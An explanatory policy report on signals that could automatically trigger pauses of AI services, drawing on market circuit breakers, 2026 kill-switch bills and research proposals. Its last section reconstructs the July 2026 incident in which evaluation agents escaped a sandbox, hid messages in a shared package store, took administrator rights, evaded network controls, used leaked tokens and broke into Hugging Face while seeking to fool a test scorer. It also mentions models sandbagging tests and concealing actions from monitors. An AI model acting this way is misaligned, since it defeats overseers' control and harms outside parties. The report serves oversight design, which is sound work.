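# Observable signals that could trigger an automatic pause of AI computing or services

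## What is an automatic pause, and what would trigger it?

An automatic pause is a temporary stop that begins when a measurement crosses a preset level, without anyone having to decide at the time. US stock exchanges have had a rule for such pauses since 1988. In artificial intelligence, an automatic pause would stop or slow AI computing or services in an emergency, on any scale from throttling one customer's account to halting many systems at once. It could act faster than a group of officials, who might still be working out what was happening when some AI failures were already over.

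A signal is a quantity or event that people observe. A trigger is the rule that starts a pause when the signal crosses a stated threshold, and a trip is one firing of that rule.

### The market-wide halt

The US rule for halting all share trading takes as its signal the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of about 500 large American companies. It compares the index during the day with its closing value on the previous trading day. The NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), from the New York Stock Exchange, gives three levels:

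| Level | Fall from previous close | Between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 2 | 13% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 3 | 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each occur only once a day. If the market reopens after a Level 1 halt and keeps falling, trading continues until the fall reaches 13 per cent. Options markets also stop during a halt. Traders know the levels beforehand because the rule, reprinted on the legal blog BrokeAndBroker, requires the exchange to publish them before 9:30 a.m. each day.

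The S&P 500's fall on 5 November 2026 shows how the thresholds are calculated. The index lost 334.89 points that day and closed at 7,353.73, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*. The previous close was 7,688.62, which put Level 1 at about 7,150, Level 2 at about 6,689 and Level 3 at about 6,151. The index finished 4.4 per cent down, about 200 points above Level 1. The next day's thresholds were calculated from the lower close, which moved Level 1 down to about 6,839.

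That daily restart matters for any rule modeled on this one. The rule measures each change against a baseline, the previous close, and a baseline that follows the signal down will miss a slow decline. Five days in a row like 5 November would reduce the index by a fifth without triggering the rule.

The thresholds came from trial and error, as the exchange recounted in *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021), a document of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. The first version was triggered when an older index, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, fell by a set number of points. By October 1997 a fall of 350 points came to only 4.5 per cent, and on 27 October the rule tripped twice and closed the market for the day. SEC staff later pointed out that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they found little evidence that trading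 had been drying up. This was a false trip, meaning a trip when there is no emergency. The exchanges raised the levels to 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Then, in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9 per cent and rebounded within minutes while trading carried on. The crash also came after 2:30 p.m., when the rule of the time no longer allowed a halt at the first level. The industry treated this as the opposite error, a missed emergency, in which the trigger does not fire or fires too late to help. The present levels date from 2012 and first tripped in March 2020, on four days, each time at Level 1.

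This is the most mature automatic pause in existence, and it has a good record of stopping trading when it is meant to, but it is unclear whether those four halts did any good. The exchange concluded that they had calmed the market. In its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), which made the rule permanent, the SEC agreed that the mechanism had worked as designed and had not appeared to harm the market, but it judged the evidence on volatility "not conclusive".

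### Why a price makes a good trigger

Four properties of a price index make the rule workable. The index is a single number with a published method of calculation, so two people with the same data get the same answer. It is updated continuously through the trading day. It is calculated and recorded by someone other than the traders a halt would stop. And it closely measures the harm, because a crash consists of falling prices.

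The exchanges considered several alternatives to the S&P 500 index, including funds and futures that track the same 500 companies. The practitioners among their advisers argued strongly for an index over anything that people can buy and sell directly. In a recent example, on 21 December 2020, a burst of orders pushed the largest S&P 500 fund from about $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in less than one second. A similar drop in a fund used as the signal for the whole market could stop trading for no reason, whereas an index spreads that risk over hundreds of shares.

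The neutral recorder, S&P Dow Jones Indices, also has flaws. It computes the S&P 500 separately in New Jersey, Chicago and London and checks the three results against each other. Yet the exchange conceded to the SEC in 2021 that the index remained a single point of failure, with no fully independent backup, and that such indices lacked regulatory oversight. Earlier that year, the SEC had charged S&P Dow Jones Indices over an undisclosed feature in a different index.

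Signals vary in how close they are to the harm. The trading halt is meant to keep the market from running out of liquidity, the supply of people willing to trade at some reasonable price. The 1997 halt was a false trip because prices fell but liquidity held up.

### What AI offers instead

Candidate AI signals come from a few activities. Training builds a model by using large amounts of data to adjust its internal numbers. Inference runs a finished model to produce answers or actions. An API (application programming interface) lets outside software send requests to a model run by its provider. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that it can use to act over many steps. Telemetry consists of measurements that machines or software automatically report about their own operation, such as how heavily a chip is working.

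Computing use is the signal closest in form to a price, since telemetry can measure it at short intervals. But each operator holds its own figures, no neutral party publishes a running total, and a pause would often stop the same company that keeps the record. A data centre at full load is also nearly always doing what its owners built it to do. Counts of API requests or active agents have the same strengths and weaknesses.

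Self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other machines, and escape from a closed test environment are much closer to the harm. But they are events with no running value to compare against a threshold, so someone has to recognise them first. Incident reports reach the authorities only after a person has noticed something and written it down, and that person may work for the company at fault. Damage in the outside world, such as a power cut or a wave of thefts, is the harm itself. Outsiders record it, but late, and a record of a power cut does not usually show whether an AI system contributed. Each candidate signal has some, but not all, of the four properties of a price.

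The gap is widest for emergencies that arise from many agents at once. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider whether artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear as a network of less capable agents that pass work to one another. Such a "patchwork" might have no clear moment of arrival. They suggest watching the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, the rate at which new collaborations yield new abilities, and the growth of stable, densely connected clusters in the network. These suggestions are sensible, but a regulator could not write any of them into a rule today as a figure with an agreed method of calculation. Tomašev and colleagues add that if the change is continuous, thresholds may need support from monitoring of trends, which brings back the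 difficulty of the daily baseline.

### Signal, decision and means

An emergency stop involves a signal, a decision to stop and a means of stopping, which proposals can easily conflate. The US stock market halt of 18 March 2020 shows the difference. The signal was a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500, reached at 12:56:17 p.m. The exchanges and their regulator had made the decision years earlier, when they wrote the rule, so nobody had to make it that afternoon. The means were the halt messages that stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares.

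Those means did not work equally well everywhere. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where futures on the index trade, did not subscribe to the data feed that carried the messages. Its staff heard of each of the March halts on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Some 4,400 contracts changed hands in the meantime, even though the signal was good and the decision to halt was instant.

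Several recent bills would require AI "kill switches", and much of the current discussion of them concerns the means of stopping a system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, describes possible interventions at many levels, from chips and buildings up to software and network connections. The owner at each level has technical control but may have had no part in developing the AI system. Action at each level can be narrow or broad, as when an operator disconnects one chip or a whole data centre. The paper argues that whoever issues an order must match information about the incident with the right intervention, so they must know where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive remedy is and whom to call. This assumes that somebody already has information about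 the incident. This report is about the signals that could provide that information, and whether any of them is good enough to act on without a person in between. It covers the decision to pause and the means of pausing only where the choice of signal depends on them.

### Four tests for a signal

A signal must first be measurable, which means that its unit, the instrument that measures it and its normal range can all be specified, and that two parties with the same records would get the same value. The S&P 500 clearly meets this test, while "suspicious behaviour by agents" would first have to be defined as a count of something.

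A signal is timely if the detection delay (the time from the start of an emergency to the trip), plus the time needed to carry out the stop, is shorter than the time the emergency takes to do irreversible damage. The sharp part of the flash crash lasted 13 minutes, so an hourly signal would have been too slow for it, though it would be fast enough for a problem that builds up over months.

Spoofing means deliberately producing a false signal or hiding a true one. A signal's resistance to spoofing depends on who could move it, in which direction and how easily. A rival or a vandal who could easily fake an emergency could shut down a service, and the trigger would fail when needed if a real emergency were easy to hide. The AI system being monitored is itself a possible spoofer. A signal can also shift without deceit, because people know where the threshold is. In 2016 a subcommittee advising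 the SEC cited evidence from China of a "magnet effect", in which selling intensified as prices neared the level that would halt trading. The exchanges looked for this effect in US data from March 2020 and found no sign of it at the first two halt levels.

The last test, the false-alarm rate, requires estimating both the number of false trips per year and the precision, which is the share of trips that are real emergencies. Precision depends on the quality of the signal and on the base rate, or how often real emergencies occur. In stock markets, past prices can at least be used to estimate how often a threshold would trip. According to the exchange's filing with the SEC, the S&P 500 had fallen 7 per cent or more below the previous close on 16 days since 1962, or about once in four years on average. No comparably long record exists for AI agents, and any data that do exist describe systems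 that their makers replace every few months.

### Accidents and adversaries

How much weight each test deserves depends on the kind of emergency. The most serious kind is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside its operators' control and control is hard or impossible to regain. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) divides recoverable cases into accidental and adversarial ones and argues that they require different mechanisms.

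Accidental loss of control arises from the way systems interact. For instance, trading agents might compete for a resource faster than people can step in, without any of them intending harm. Breaking the connection between the systems stops such a process, so Gruetzemacher thinks it suits circuit breakers, which engineers install beforehand. These act automatically, and operators can reset them quickly. Adversarial loss of control involves an AI system that works against its operators and adapts to what they do. For this he wants deliberate escalation, with each step authorised at a higher level than the last and kept in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because an early reset would give the system another chance. He also thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for the most drastic measures, such as cutting off power, because a false alarm would do so much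 damage. His one exception is a breaker with an extreme threshold, for cases where people have already lost the ability to act.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and it explains why spoofing matters much more in the hostile case than in the accidental one, since a runaway feedback loop involves no deliberate concealment. But a trigger has to fire before anyone knows which case they are facing. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework and lists the difficulty of telling the two cases apart during detection as a limitation. In one of his accidental scenarios, AI systems embedded across several kinds of infrastructure begin to reinforce one another, which would look like hostile action from outside. In another, people gradually hand decisions over to AI over years, and it is hard to see what a quick-reset breaker could do about that.

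He is more confident that circuit breakers "can be designed and deployed now", with little political difficulty, because markets, power grids and nuclear reactors already have them. He may well be right about the politics, but engineers in each of those fields had a quantity to measure, such as a price or grid frequency, before they built the breaker. A short automatic pause might still be worth having in an adversarial case, to give people time to decide on a stronger response, provided that the suspected system could not suppress the signal.

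## Which triggers have been proposed, and would any act without a human decision?

Federal and California lawmakers proposed several plans in 2026 for stopping AI systems in an emergency. Unlike the stock market halt, each plan relies on a person to review the evidence and decide, and most state the condition for acting in words that someone would have to interpret at the time. The proposals that come closer to an automatic trigger are in research papers.

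The plans differ in how much they leave to human judgement. The stock market rule is fully automatic. With a semi-automatic trigger, a person or a test establishes that something has happened, and a rule agreed beforehand then requires the pause. Under a discretionary power, someone reviews the evidence and decides whether to pause.

### Covered incidents in the AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed bill is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Lieu's office published the text in a draft dated 13 July. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. It would apply to systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing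 at cloud prices, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems.

The power to give orders depends on a "covered incident", and there are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
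- a loss-of-control scenario

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The definition includes a system acting against instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission, or subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. It also includes a system gaining unauthorised access to its own model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run a copy.

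Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the power as one for cases in which a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. The bill's text is broader, because three of its four incidents require no harm. A pause could therefore come before anyone is hurt, for example when a system resists a shutdown command, rather than only after people have died.

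The only numbers in the list are the figures for deaths and damage, which are much lower than those in SB 53, California's 2025 law on large AI models. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says the law defines catastrophic risk as 50 or more deaths, more than $1 billion of theft or damage, or an incident involving chemical or biological weapons. The lower federal figures would catch more emergencies, but still only after ten people had died or the financial losses had occurred.

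Interference with a shutdown is the easiest of the four events to identify, because a log can record both the operator's command and the system continuing to run. The wording does not specify who interferes, so an employee or outside hacker who blocked the command would also count. Interference could justify a stronger response, but it could hardly be the first warning, because someone must already have been worried enough to try to shut the system down.

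Concealment poses a different problem because the system is hiding from the monitoring that should detect it. Officials would learn of the incident only if the concealment failed or another instrument exposed it. The definition also includes "intention", and no agreed instrument measures an AI system's intentions.

The loss-of-control definition is too broad to work as an automatic rule. Read literally, it covers an agent that is told to fix some software until it passes its tests and edits the tests instead, because the agent has pursued a goal that nobody intended. A trigger based on that reading would fire constantly. For the definition to work, a person has to decide which cases are serious, and the bill gives that job to the Secretary.

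### An order that follows the incident

Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to determine that a covered incident "has occurred". The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the department's cyber defence arm, and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. After that, the Secretary "may" order a proportionate response, such as stopping inference, cutting off users, suspending particular accounts or shutting the system down.

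This power is discretionary and applies to past events. Even with a perfect signal, several officials would need time to confer, and the bill sets no deadline for them. It also gives companies up to 15 days to report an incident, so the Secretary might have nothing to determine until much of the damage was over.

Elsewhere the bill looks ahead. It tells the Secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to take graduated measures when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident. The measures are:

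- throttling the rate of inference, user access or the computing allotted to the system
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
- suspending it
- shutting it down
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version

The Secretary must also consider whether such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says the Act would "authorize and establish" a graduated response framework, but the text only obliges the Secretary to consider requiring the capability. The emergency power can be used only after an incident has occurred.

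There is no obvious reason for the order power to be narrower than the framework. The enforcement clauses let the Secretary refer a violation of the Act to the Attorney General if it "is about to occur". The same wording in the order power would allow earlier action, but it would also make mistaken orders more likely, since a prediction is harder to check than an event.

Of the bill's provisions, the graduated framework probably leaves the most room for an automatic trigger. The department could write a rule under which a company's own equipment throttles a system when a specified signal crosses a set level. The bill does not appear to forbid such a rule, but it does not require one either. It also does not specify what would count as evidence of a credible risk, so the officials who wrote the rule would have to choose the signals.

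A mistaken order could last for some time. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would then have five days to answer, with no answer counting as a refusal. A company that used the full 48 hours could therefore wait a week before going to the federal appeals court in Washington. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and defying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, whereas a Level 1 halt in the stock market can end after 15 minutes. A power with these consequences needs a person who is accountable for its use, but a short automatic throttle would need much less oversight.

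### The exclusion for testing

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and the bill excludes it only if it takes place in a controlled environment. The exclusion makes sense because testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately, and a company would be less willing to test if a bad result could lead to a federal shutdown order.

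In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models escaped from an internal evaluation and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill's exclusion for "structured testing" would probably cover that incident, unless the Secretary decided that the test ended when the agents got out. This is uncertain because the bill does not define the term. The gap is awkward because Lieu cited unauthorised hacks of other companies as the reason to pass the bill in 2026, in an August interview posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). If the exclusion applied only to events whose effects stay inside the test environment, it would protect honest testing, and the bill would still cover an escape.

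### A switch in the developer's hands

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch but let the developer decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked the request, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

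Paul objected to the scope, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could delay action. Neither man settled what should trigger the switch. Kennedy spoke of a system that becomes uncontrollable but did not say how to recognise one.

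Giving the developer control of the switch has some advantages. The developer sees its own telemetry first and can act without having to convince a government department. It could also attach an automatic trigger to the switch. But it loses revenue from every pause, and a law that requires only a switch sets no trigger at which the developer must pause.

### California's order and the plan that followed

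In an executive order of 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory kill switch for the most advanced AI models was feasible. The order did not impose one (The Korea Times, *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). Newsom also asked the agencies to consider making companies report loss-of-control incidents. Two years earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to promptly carry out a full shutdown (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

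The agencies responded with a proposed trigger in "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", a report that the governor's office promoted on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could order a model halted if they had "compelling evidence" that a catastrophe was imminent or that people were in serious danger of losing control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order when the danger had passed.

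Another condition for state intervention is that the developer "cannot or will not contain" the danger, as Saxena puts it in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power more narrowly, as applying when companies refuse to act.

The California test has an important advantage over the federal one because an imminent threat is enough to meet it, so nobody has to wait for an incident. The condition about containment reduces that advantage. Officials would have to find out what the company was doing and judge that it was failing, and in a fast emergency the company might still be trying. "Compelling evidence" is also a demanding standard, which should keep false triggers rare but lead to more missed emergencies. Most of the evidence would have to come from the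 company under suspicion.

The plan comes closest to a numerical signal in its treatment of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The state would have a standby power to cap automated AI research once that research created a material risk of catastrophe. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the cap would limit the computing power a company could devote to having AI systems do AI research. CalMatters reports that developers would have to disclose how much computing they use for this work. Two auditors with the same records could agree on that amount, so a legislature could set a level at which the cap applied automatically, although "AI research" would first need a careful definition.

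The plan does not set such a level and leaves the state to judge when the risk has become material. AI Special Session's campaign page, *Newsom: call a special session on AI safety*, quotes the report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaigners want the cap now because they fear that it may be too late by the time the danger is clear. Their worry applies to any discretionary trigger whose evidence builds gradually, since there may be no particular day on which waiting looks unreasonable. An immediate cap would not depend on detecting the danger, but it would be permanent and would restrict research even if no emergency ever came.

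### Where the proposals stand

As of early December 2026, California had no new shutdown power. In late November, Newsom had asked lawmakers to pass his proposals within 30 days. On 1 December he said four lawmakers had drafted bills, and that he would issue another order the following week so agencies could prepare for laws he expected to pass within months. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) also quotes Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promising to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

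Quick passage is unlikely because the new Legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then break until 4 January, the day Becerra takes office. The legislative expert Chris Micheli expected the new governor and Legislature to take up AI regulation in January, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026).

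The federal bills are further from becoming law. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site, listed H.R. 9917 as in committee in late August. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Kennedy's bill faces the same deadline after an attempt to pass it faster failed. Senators of both parties had already predicted in mid-September that no AI bill would advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

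### Evaluation results as a trigger

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, proposed acting earlier, based on what a model can do in tests. Under the scheme in their paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed a set of evaluations, its developer would pause certain research and development work. Other developers would be told of the result and pause related work, and all would resume only after putting adequate safety measures in place.

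The scheme is semi-automatic. People must run and interpret the tests, but a failure then leads to a pause under a rule the parties already know. Alaga and Schuett considered versions ranging from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal requirement. They saw antitrust law as a particular obstacle, because competitors who jointly agree to stop work can look like a cartel.

AI companies later adopted a weaker version of the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, and the promises lack the coordination that was new in the 2023 scheme, so a failed evaluation at one company does not oblige its rivals to pause.

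Holden Karnofsky used the term "tripwire capabilities" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. A tripwire capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, would call for strong protective measures if a model had it. The idea would fit a single centralised AI project especially well, because one body would run the tests and control the computing, so it could pause without negotiating with competitors.

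A failed evaluation can provide a signal before a model reaches the public, and a fixed test with a fixed pass mark is reasonably measurable. But it cannot detect an emergency that begins between tests. It can also be spoofed, since a developer can choose easy tests and a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Using it as a trigger conflicts directly with the AI Kill Switch Act, which disregards events in testing. The two could still work together if test results determined whether a company may continue with a model and the Act's emergency power covered events outside the laboratory.

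### Signals from networks of agents

The proposed triggers most like a continuously updated market price concern groups of AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind also list the frequency of transactions between agents, signs that one group is monopolising resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools.

Transaction frequency is a simple count that software could compare with a threshold every second, though someone would still have to decide what counts as a transaction and how to allow for busy periods. Resource monopolisation is harder to measure because it requires knowing which agents belong together, and a hostile group could spread itself over many accounts. A count of new tools needs a rule for what is new, because agents constantly write small programs in normal work.

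The table sorts the proposals by people's role in them. It includes the circuit breakers that Gruetzemacher recommends for accidental loss of control.

| Proposal | What would set it off | Who would decide | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, emergency order | A covered incident that has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Discretionary |
| AI Kill Switch Act, graduated measures | Evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident | Open until the department writes a rule | Open; could become automatic |
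| AI Emergency Button Act | A system that becomes uncontrollable | The developer | Discretionary |
| California emergency shutdown | An imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of loss of control that the developer fails to contain | State officials | Discretionary |
| California cap on automated AI research | A material risk of catastrophe | State officials | Discretionary |
| *Coordinated Pausing* | A model that fails a set of evaluations | Evaluators judge the result, and the rule requires the pause | Semi-automatic |
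| Tripwire capabilities | A model that shows a listed capability | Evaluators judge the result, and a prior commitment requires action | Semi-automatic |
| Google DeepMind indicators | Unusual transaction rates, concentration of resources or tool creation | Nobody, once someone had set thresholds | Automatic in principle |
| Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers | A runaway interaction between systems | Nobody, once engineers had installed them | Automatic |

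The last two rows describe triggers that could act without a human decision, but neither includes a numerical threshold that an engineer could implement. The only figures for harm, 10 deaths and $100 million, apply to a power that a cabinet secretary may decline to use.

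## What warning signs preceded the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026?

OpenAI staff noticed signs of trouble three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, on 11 July 2026. The first time was more than six weeks before the break-in. An automatic rule could have acted on any of these signs, so the incident is a useful test for simple triggers, although a rule chosen in hindsight will always look better than one chosen in advance.

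OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest account of the break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, gives an outside view. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a colleague from Redwood Research at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what its staff saw and decided.

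### Notes in a shared service

The agents that broke out were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct internet access. Agents had to install software, so the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a package store OpenAI hosted internally. Many runs used the same login to the store, so agents could reach one another even though OpenAI meant to keep them apart.

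Agents first wrote a file to the store on 20 April, 82 days before the intrusion, and nobody appears to have noticed. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file that was missing from its task and left a note asking other agents for a copy. The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, and they came to use the store as a message board. The shared login already let them write to the store, so they did not have to break into anything.

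By 26 May, 46 days before the intrusion, agents had exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. At about the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI does not report what the team concluded or whom it told.

Agents in an unrelated research run went further that day. They found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public and used them to create files and a web relay on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July intrusion, but agents were already using other people's credentials to write to another company's platform.

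Closing the message board in May might also have changed a model that OpenAI trained later, though nobody has tested that. On 11 June OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model that could read messages left by earlier agents, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a reconstruction from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. METR estimates that this model powered about 95 per cent of the agents in the July attack. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some unauthorised communication between agents, and that the more serious kind rose sharply during one of the runs that produced the model.

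### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the store and created two administrator accounts. The next day, 14 days before the intrusion, a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep in its research network. This is when a program tries many network connections in turn to see which services answer, often in preparation for an attack.

The responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

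OpenAI does not give their reasons, but one possible reason is that the port sweep looked like part of the test. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, and OpenAI runs it with the usual safeguards against hacking turned off, so a port sweep that would be alarming from an accountant's laptop might seem normal there. This explains the port sweep better than the message board, which was not part of the test.

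The agents kept their administrator rights for another week. By 29 June they could run their own commands on the store's server, and they continued to share credentials and results on the board.

### An outage, a stop and a restart

Late on 4 July, a week before the intrusion, the agents' activity overloaded the store and took it down. Monitoring systems raised an alert on 5 July, and this time the responders found an administrator account that no staff member had created. They concluded that someone or something had taken over the store. OpenAI took it offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. METR reports that OpenAI also paused some evaluations.

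On 6 July OpenAI brought a rebuilt store online without the old messages and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, two days after the stop and four days before the intrusion.

Nobody could overlook the signal that led to this pause, because a service that everyone used had stopped working. But OpenAI used the two days to repair the store and block the known route to administrator rights. Although the responders of 27 June had already identified the message board, OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not then know of it or see why it mattered.

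The earliest runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, about three hours later.

### From internet access to intrusion

On 8 July, three days before the break-in, agents set up a new message board by writing their messages into folder names. METR found that 53 agents posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours of the board that became the main one. OpenAI reports no alert to its staff between the restart and 19 July.

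On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that was trying to reach the internet, and the agent found a way around them. The same day, agents took control of a test application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal had left open to the public. Modal's own systems were not breached. If that takeover counts as harm to an outsider, the first such harm came two days before the Hugging Face intrusion, and a trigger meant to protect outsiders should have fired by then.

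On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them to the board. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July a Hugging Face server returned confidential information to an agent, and at 16:07 agents ran their own commands on one of the company's machines. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR found that they were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored, so they could fool the scorer on tasks they could not solve. Many of those tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

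Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack from the company's side. A repost of its findings, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, reports about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July and says the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems. The agents took credentials and private source code. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, the only customer content they reached was ExploitGym solutions in five datasets.

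A large share of the agents stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but it does not know which. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts and look for related ones. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, five days after the intrusion began. By then it had concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but it did not know whose model the agents ran on. It also changed its alerting so that a severe signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

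OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual requests involving accounts and permissions connected to the package store. Staff traced the requests to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37, but they did not yet connect this activity with Hugging Face.

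In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an internal OpenAI store, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. They also took full control of one of the machines the package store ran on. Even when a signal works, damage can spread before people act on it.

On 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and Willison notes that this was how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

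### Replaying the case with simple rules

The table shows when some simple rules would have started a pause, based on the published dates. Each rule takes effect the first time its condition is met. Nobody was using these rules at the time, and some would have needed monitoring that OpenAI may not have had.

| Rule | First trip | Time before the intrusion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent writes any file to the package store | 20 April | 82 days | Harmless test files would trip it |
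| A run reaches the internet without permission | 26 May | 46 days | Some runs had permission, so the rule needs an accurate list |
| An administrator account appears that staff did not create | 26 June | 15 days | An intruder with those rights might alter the records |
| A port sweep occurs in the research network | 27 June | 14 days | Hacking tests may cause many |
| A shared service fails under heavy load | 4 July | 7 days | Ordinary faults also cause outages |
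| Unusual account requests reach the package store | 19 July | None; 8 days late | Depends on what counts as unusual |

The rule about administrator accounts looks best to me on paper, but the word "paper" matters.

Using unauthorised accounts as a warning sign requires no estimate of normal activity, because the expected number is zero. But someone has to compare new accounts with a record of what staff did, and OpenAI's responders found the unauthorised account only on 5 July, when the outage prompted them to look.

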